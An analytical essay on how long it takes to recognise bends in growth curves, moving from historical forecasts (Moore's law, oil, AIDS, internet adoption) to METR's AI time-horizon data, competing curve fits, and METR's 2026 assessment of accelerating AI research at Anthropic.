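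Modis had more success with AIDS. He fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988, when other forecasts of the disease ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. His curve levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths and was almost complete by 1994. Later data confirmed this forecast, staying close to the curve until about 1995, after which deaths fell as treatment improved. Modis's explanation for the ceiling is much weaker. He suggests that American society limited the disease through a "subconscious collective concern", but offers no independent evidence for this.

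### Moore's law and the spread of the internet

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. Chips had improved through larger areas, smaller components and cleverer layouts. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years because he judged that there was little room left to improve layouts. By looking at each cause of growth separately, he could forecast the slowdown before it appeared in the component counts.

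Predicting the end of the trend proved harder, even for Moore. Modis reports that in 1995 Moore expected five more generations of chips, which at two years each would have taken until about 2005. In 2012 Modis based his eightfold limit on a later forecast by Moore that put the end around 2015 but still allowed three more generations.

Later graphics chips passed that limit. Nvidia's largest had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an 11-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold increase, so the pace had slowed to a doubling about every 2.9 years. The comparison is rough because Modis's forecast concerned Intel's processors, but it suggests that he correctly predicted the slowdown but set the ceiling too low.

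The end of Moore's law still has no accepted date. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead, and within days Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it was alive. They were partly talking about different quantities, Huang about the performance a given amount of money buys and Gelsinger about the number of transistors engineers can fit together. Both also had commercial reasons for their views.

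Modis also saw an inflection point in the release dates of Microsoft's Windows. In his model of linked S-curves, generations last longest around the middle of the overall curve. Windows XP had lasted longest before Microsoft replaced it, so he took it as the midpoint and expected the whole process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, had no successor until 2021. That gap was longer than the one after XP, which had been the longest only when Modis made his forecast.

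His forecast for the internet failed by a wider margin. In 2005 Modis argued that the rush to get online was ending. He thought American use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that use in the European Union would not go much above 67 per cent. He expected use in the rest of the world to rise from 18 to 33 per cent within ten years and then level off. He repeated these figures in 2012.

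By 2025 about three-quarters of the world's people were online, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union. Use is now above 90 per cent in the United States and the European Union, which implies roughly 70 per cent elsewhere, about twice Modis's ceiling of 33 per cent. He expected that ceiling to be temporary, with about ten years of slow growth while poorer countries built infrastructure, followed by a new S-curve. But the slow decade never came, because cheap mobile phones brought people online without most of the infrastructure he had in mind.

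The only firm limit in this case was 100 per cent of the population. Modis's ceilings came from fitting curves to recent data, which described the people the existing technology could reach.

### What made some bends recognisable

The delays in the cases where people did recognise a bend vary from weeks to more than a decade.

| Bend | Delay before recognition | What people counted | How often figures arrived |
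|---|---|---|---|
| Peak growth rate of world population | 10 to 15 years | Estimates based on censuses | Every few years |
| Peak yearly increase in world population | Somewhat under 10 years | Estimates based on censuses | Every few years |
| Peak of US oil output in 1970 | About 5 years | Nearly every barrel | Monthly |
| Peak of a COVID-19 wave | Weeks | Only cases that tests had confirmed | Daily |

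Frequent data help, but how much a delay matters also depends on the speed of the process. At 2 per cent a year, population doubles every 35 years, so a delay of 10 to 15 years is less than half a doubling. A two-week delay in an epidemic that doubles every three days is more than four doublings. By this standard the demographers recognised the bend quickly, which was possible because errors in the world total were only a few per cent, far less than a doubling. The worked example for AI in the previous section assumed much larger errors, of half a doubling in each reading.

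A complete count makes it easier to see that output has peaked or growth has slowed, but it cannot show that the change is permanent. American oil output was among the best-recorded cases here, yet its peak stood for 48 years before output exceeded it. This is a serious problem if the Singularity is defined as an inflection point, because that definition requires that no later yearly gain be larger. It is less serious if the Singularity is defined as a threshold of speed, because progress will still have reached the threshold even if its pace later changes.

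A known limit helps only if it is what stops growth. Hubbert's estimate of recoverable oil was good enough for the methods of his time. Bogue and Moore saw a bend coming without relying on a limit, because they had looked at the causes of growth. Bogue was watching birth-control programmes, and Moore knew which source of improvement was nearly exhausted.

These cases are not a fair sample, so their delays can't be assumed to be typical. Von Foerster's paper is famous partly because of its theatrical date, as MacEachern points out, and Hubbert's because its American forecast came true. Hubbert's world forecast gets less attention. Modis's AIDS and internet forecasts appear in the same chapter and use the same method, but someone who remembered only one of them would judge the method very differently depending on which one it was.

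Bends that nobody noticed are missing from the historical record, so the known delays probably understate how long recognition takes. Smil places an earlier turn in world population, from near-stagnation to sustained growth, in the first half of the seventeenth century, when nobody had a clear idea of how many people there were. Historians can now date that turn roughly, but similar turns in quantities that no one later reconstructed have left no record. Forgotten false alarms are also missing, which makes announced bends look more reliable than they were. The collection of peak-oil forecasts is more informative than any single famous case because it includes the failures. Most of the announced peaks in it whose dates have passed did not happen.

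## What public measurements of AI capability show

Anyone looking for a bend in the curve of AI capability has only a few years of data. A set of test tasks also stops giving useful measurements once the best AI systems can do nearly all of them. Both problems affect METR's time horizon, the most widely discussed record of AI progress.

### METR's trend and the end of its scale

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that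 take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is nearly twice the pace Kwa and colleagues found.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length could change it, for instance if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

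METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Its progress report for February 2026 already called the new set "nearly saturated". A test is saturated when scores can hardly rise because it has no harder questions left. That month METR also published its first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, lowering the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Its revised estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and that Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit.

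At this end of the scale, a few tasks or the choice of formula can greatly change the result. Later in March, METR recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 using only tasks it had never made public, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of public research tasks on which the model did very well. METR also tried counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record but lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for those failures and could drop more steeply.

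In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at more than 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR stopped giving precise estimates beyond that point. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but people have rarely completed the longest tasks under timed conditions. A statistician who works with METR said that in the earlier set, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time, and the rest had estimated times.

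Exam scores flatten as they approach the maximum, which can be mistaken for a plateau in capability. A time horizon can instead rise sharply as a model nears the limit of the test, because the fitted curve reaches 50 per cent success beyond the longest tasks, where no data constrain it. A model that passed every task would have an infinite time horizon. Understanding AI concluded in early 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration with Opus 4.6 was real.

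The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. Since the time horizon has kept doubling at least as fast in the harder range, ability on Fithian's scale must have sped up by more than METR's chart suggests.

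### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the time horizon had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, by release date, of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in minutes squared, since every model in the data had a time horizon under three hours. Taking square roots, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

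Squared error in minutes gives the last few models nearly all the weight. Suppose a curve misses every model by 20 per cent. A model with a time horizon of 5 minutes is missed by 1 minute, which adds 1 to the total. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, is missed by 32 minutes, which adds about 1,050. The four latest models would account for roughly nine-tenths of the total error, so the fit depends mainly on those four. METR instead fits its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, where a 20 per cent miss counts the same for every model. Scoring that exponential by squared error in minutes uses a measure it was not fitted to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

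A logistic curve has an inflection point in minutes but none in log-minutes, so anyone who defines the Singularity as an inflection point in the time horizon has to use the minutes scale. But the data are too rough for this. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes means an hour or more either way. Some of this error is common to all models because they attempt the same tasks, so it matters less for the shape of the curve. Even so, the difference between missing by 5 minutes and missing by 18 is weak evidence for either curve.

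Ge and colleagues also tested the curve only on the models they had fitted it to, because they had so few models. They list this as a limitation and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than make a firm forecast of their own. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a more assertive title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract makes much the same argument.

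Later models have since provided the missing test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The fitted curve must therefore have stood at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at that point, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes.

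| Model | When METR published the result | Time horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Over 16 hours | Over 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | About 12 |

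The Opus 4.5 result alone doesn't refute the curve, because its confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, below the curve's ceiling. METR wrote in January 2026 that it could not tell whether the model's true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The corrected interval for Opus 4.6 starts at about 5 hours, well above the ceiling. METR published its first result for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint.

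The fit probably went wrong because of a period of slow growth. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the time horizon rose from 92 minutes to 162, a doubling time of nearly nine months. That period had most of the weight in the fit, and a logistic curve that bends in the middle of it fits well. The slow period ended days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In the worked example on detection delays, it took eight months of monthly readings to confirm that the pace had halved. The slow period here lasted seven months and included only four record-setting models.

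METR declines to fit a logistic curve because, with data from before a bend, small differences in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In January 2026, Cotra calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's long-run exponential trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for the faster recent pace, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The best model was at about 12 hours by February and around 40 by November. The old exponential was therefore too low by a factor of about two, and the S-curve by a factor of about twelve.

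### Base models, reasoning models and the last S-curve

Ge and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on that ceiling. They suggest that AI has climbed two S-curves in succession. The first was the improvement of base models through more data and larger size. The second began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They assume that the two kinds of progress multiply:

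h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the base capability and r is the quality of reasoning. Both b and r are logistic curves over time, and r applies only to reasoning models. In the fit to METR's data, b had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

They support this with a theorem about a product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

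f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α ≥ 2

The theorem divides the growth into three phases. Before time zero, f grows like e^(kx). From then until the last curve's inflection point it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after that it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The middle phase is easier to follow through growth rates, because the proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the rates of its parts. Each logistic curve grows at a rate of 1 while far below its ceiling, ½ at its inflection point and almost 0 near the top. The product of three curves starts at a rate of 3, which falls to about 2 when the first curve levels off, then to about 1, then to 0. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress that continues until the last inflection point, but note that the rate falls along the way.

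In METR's record, by contrast, doubling times got shorter. The theorem's curve can't produce shortening doubling times because all its parts are already growing at full speed at the start, but the fitted model can, because the term 1 + γ₂r stays near 1 until reasoning starts growing quickly and then adds a new source of growth. So the theorem gives little support to the two-part model as an account of the years since 2023.

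The theorem implies that, in absolute terms, f keeps speeding up as it passes the inflection point of every part except the last, because the parts still to come are growing fast enough to outweigh the slowdown. The whole curve has a single inflection point, close to that of its last part. To recognise it, an observer would have to know that no further technology was on the way, which no measurement of capability can show. Ge and colleagues make much the same point when they leave the question of another breakthrough to people who know the field.

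This also makes their forecast hard to refute. By METR's reported figures, the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, four months after the model's forecast diverged from the exponential. That counts against the forecast as fitted, but a supporter of the theory could reply that a new S-curve has begun, just as Kurzweil could explain computing's long exponential growth as a series of methods replacing one another.

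### Four shapes that fit the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four curves for AI ability over time on equal terms. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, as examiners do with questions and students. The first curve is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon because ability is on a logarithmic scale. The others are a quadratic, which accelerates steadily; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve with a ceiling.

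Moss scored each version by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The versions scored almost the same, but their forecasts differed. The table gives the average date at which each path reaches two very long time horizons, with 95 per cent ranges.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
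| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because Moss treated the human completion times as exact. A METR researcher objected that Moss had used only the newer models, and expected data back to 2019 to favour a straight line or a slight acceleration. Moss refitted the curves to the full record, and their scores were still close. The older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

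Moss also tried fitting METR's record with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This kind of analysis starts with a range of plausible dates, called the prior, which the data then narrow. Here the range "didn't really move from the prior at all", so the record held almost no information about the date of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### Testing curves on models they haven't seen

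Leaving out scattered results tests whether a curve can fill gaps in past data. Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, used a harder test. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, used it to predict the following months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

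Epoch AI tested eight curves this way on four measures: ECI, the time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so the study shows that progress sped up but not exactly by how much.

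A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best, and Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. The first is that models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them to work that way. The second is that the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short a period to reveal a change of pace. The first explanation would mean that the acceleration is narrower than it looks, while the second would mean that progress on WeirdML may have accelerated too. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

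This is better evidence than a close fit to past data, but it only concerns speed. None of the eight curves was an S-curve. Five could only accelerate, one was a single straight line, and the other two could have shown a slowdown. Predicting six months ahead also wouldn't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve whose ceiling is still far off.

People took many months to recognise this bend. By 11 months after the release of o1-preview in September 2024, Greenblatt was suggesting that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's comparison came after 19 months. These delays are longer than the two to five months in the simulations and the worked example, partly because new records come less often than once a month and partly because nobody was running such a test continuously. However, observers knew roughly when to look for a change because OpenAI had announced a new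 kind of model, which a series of numbers alone would not have told them.

It is less clear whether progress has since reached twice its earlier pace. The reported fall in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months is a 1.9-fold acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimates the same acceleration for Anthropic's models, though from a later starting date. With errors of 10 per cent or more, the true value in either case could be above or below 2.

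In early 2026 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from that time, measured the pace at a doubling every 3.5 months and drew several possible continuations, including a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The November figure counts against that continuation but doesn't rule out the same slowdown a year later.

### Slowdown, plateau or saturated test

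When scores rise more slowly than before, the models may be improving more slowly, they may have stopped improving, or the test may have run out of hard questions. An overall score can look the same in all three cases, but readers can usually distinguish them by looking at the results on individual tasks.

| | Hardest tasks in the set | Upper end of the error range | After testers add harder tasks |
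|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | New models solve more of them, but slowly | Stays close to the estimate | New models still lead by a little |
| Plateau | New models fail the same ones as old models | Stays close to the estimate | New models do no better than old ones |
| Saturated test | New models solve nearly all of them | Runs far above the estimate | New models pull ahead again |

METR's tasks were saturated in 2026. The best models solved some of the hardest tasks, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than five times the estimate, and METR could continue the trend by using longer tasks. Saturation does not explain the slow period in 2025, when time horizons were under three hours and the models still had plenty of tasks left to solve. Progress may really have slowed for a while.

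The three studies handle this problem differently. Ge and colleagues fit a curve to one number per model, which can't separate the three cases. Moss estimates difficulty and ability jointly, so a model that solves everything gets a high but imprecise ability estimate. Epoch AI combines benchmarks so that harder ones can still distinguish models after easier ones saturate. For WeirdML, it also rescaled the scores to run from random guessing to the highest possible score, which removes part of the flattening near the top.

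The remedy in each case is harder tasks, but models now saturate those within months. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating a separate set of tasks that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon on these tasks between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had forecast about 30 minutes for the end of the decade. That forecast was years too slow, but one model's result on a nearly saturated test can't show whether the pace of progress has changed or Astra was a single jump.

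Even a test with many hard tasks measures only the kind of work it contains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The curve for one of these measures could therefore bend without a bend appearing in the other.

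### Dated achievements

A single result can show how far AI capability has advanced when tests can no longer measure it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

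The certification fully counted as recognition, and it took one day. If someone had defined the Singularity in advance as the moment when AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, everyone could now agree that it had come, without needing a curve, a ceiling or a unit of capability. The date is only the latest at which the capability could have arrived, because the same system might have managed the proof weeks earlier if someone had asked.

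The proof does not show where AI is on an S-curve. Measuring a rate of progress requires at least two capability levels on a common scale, and locating an inflection point requires at least three. The Riemann hypothesis has no position on METR's scale because no person had ever proved it, so there is no human completion time. A list of famous results by date would not give a pace either, unless someone decided how much each result counts. Modis faced the same difficulty with his milestones and assumed that all were equally important. Such a list would also omit the problems that AI tried and failed to solve, since they have no dates.

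How quickly people can recognise an achievement also depends on the kind of work. METR published its November update on the same day as the proof, and some of the new tasks call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. No program can confirm overnight that a research idea is good. Reinforcement learning also improves AI most easily at work that a computer can check, so the achievements that people can recognise fastest tend to come from the fields where AI is furthest ahead. If the definition covers a broad range of work, an observer who relied on those achievements would tend to announce expert-level AI too early.

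## What evidence from inside AI companies adds

Outsiders can test only the models a company releases. The company also knows how its unreleased models score, how much computing power and how many people went into each one, and how much of the work AI did. This information could reveal a change in the pace of progress sooner, and might show whether AI caused it. Most of the inside evidence so far concerns a speed threshold, because Anthropic wrote one into its safety policy and then let METR study its progress from inside the company.

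### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct attempt yet to recognise a doubling of pace near the time it happened. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the visit lasted from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely largely on the company's own measurements of them.

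The main public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. The table gives the results, as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
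| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures are good evidence that progress sped up, but they don't show whether its pace doubled. If the true figure is as likely to be above 1.9 as below it, the chance that it exceeds 2 is slightly under 50%.

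METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

A threshold of "twice the earlier pace" also has to name the earlier period. Most of METR's baseline comes after the industry-wide acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI put at 90 per cent. If Anthropic's models shared in that acceleration, they are now improving about 3.6 times as fast as the industry's best models did before it. But METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow during the baseline period, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

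Unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He thinks recent internal models rule out that explanation, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Distinguishing a jump from a lasting change of pace requires data from after the jump, which AI companies have before anyone else.

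The index has weaknesses that inside access doesn't remove. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for that model and that some reasonable selections of benchmarks favoured it more than others. Few tests and models appeared in both the internal and public data, which made it harder to put the two sets of data on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

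The index also lags by design. It measures what went into building a model, so any help the model gives researchers shows up only in its successors' scores. A company could double the speed of its research, and the index would not move until its next model.

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Progress on work that needs judgement may have sped up less.

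### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

Part of the argument rests on ruling out other causes. If Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before, its models would have improved faster without any help from AI. METR had the compute figures and was confident that this did not explain the acceleration. Other possible causes remain, such as more staff, better human ideas or a change in what the company trained its models to do. METR thought that these probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

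Anthropic's index had already made a similar upward turn when Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, but the company attributed it to advances by human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A capability curve doesn't show whether humans or AI did the research, so anyone who wants to know whether AI has begun to speed up its own development has to look at how people and AI systems did the work.

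METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". So if METR's 80 per cent figure is roughly right, AI produced most of the acceleration while people still directed the most important work. A definition of the Singularity that requires AI to improve itself without people would not yet apply, even if progress had more than doubled in speed.

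Outsiders can't check the figure of 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

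METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Publishing everything would let outsiders judge the case for themselves, but they might still disagree about it.

Some details of the process also affect how far to trust the result. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capability research. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so the assessment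 did not simply confirm what its authors already believed.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's statements about its pace changed several times in 2026. In its February risk report, the company treated the danger from automated research as slight, based partly on a staff survey. In April, it described the effect of AI on its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and coarse questions, and pointed out that AI might accelerate research substantially before it could do all of it.

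A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, took effect in July. It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting it:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to advance twice as fast as it did at its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
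- The acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This definition is more usable than most because it gives a multiple, a baseline and a cause. But it doesn't specify the measure of capability, and "observes or expects" mixes recognition with prediction. Anthropic can meet the threshold based on a forecast, before its pace has doubled.

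On 14 August Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July. The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests of research tasks.

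*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

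The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A company that reports only which side of the threshold it is on gives the public a definite answer that its evidence doesn't support. Publishing the estimate with its error range would have avoided this and shown in August that a doubling was already a serious possibility.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its main assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the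 assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed that threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a prediction, and Anthropic could make it while still doubting that AI had already doubled its pace.

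If the July models did cross the threshold, METR took a little under four months to say publicly that this was plausible, and it could not say anything stronger. That is faster than the 19 months it took for Epoch AI's comparison to confirm the acceleration associated with reasoning models. Part of METR's delay was writing, review and redaction, which better statistics would not shorten. Inside access helped METR find the acceleration, but nobody can give the date on which the pace passed 2.

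### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that researchers at Anthropic must be working far more than twice as fast if AI has doubled the overall pace. The argument starts from effective compute, a measure of how much capability a developer can get from its chips:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

When two quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. Write a for the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c for that of training compute. If the overall pace rises by a factor s while c stays the same, the new rate of algorithmic progress, a′, must satisfy

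a′ + c = s(a + c), so a′/a = s + (s − 1)c/a

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The formula gives that range if compute has contributed between 50% and 100% as much as algorithms.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

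With experiment compute unchanged, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. The table applies both steps to several of METR's figures.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

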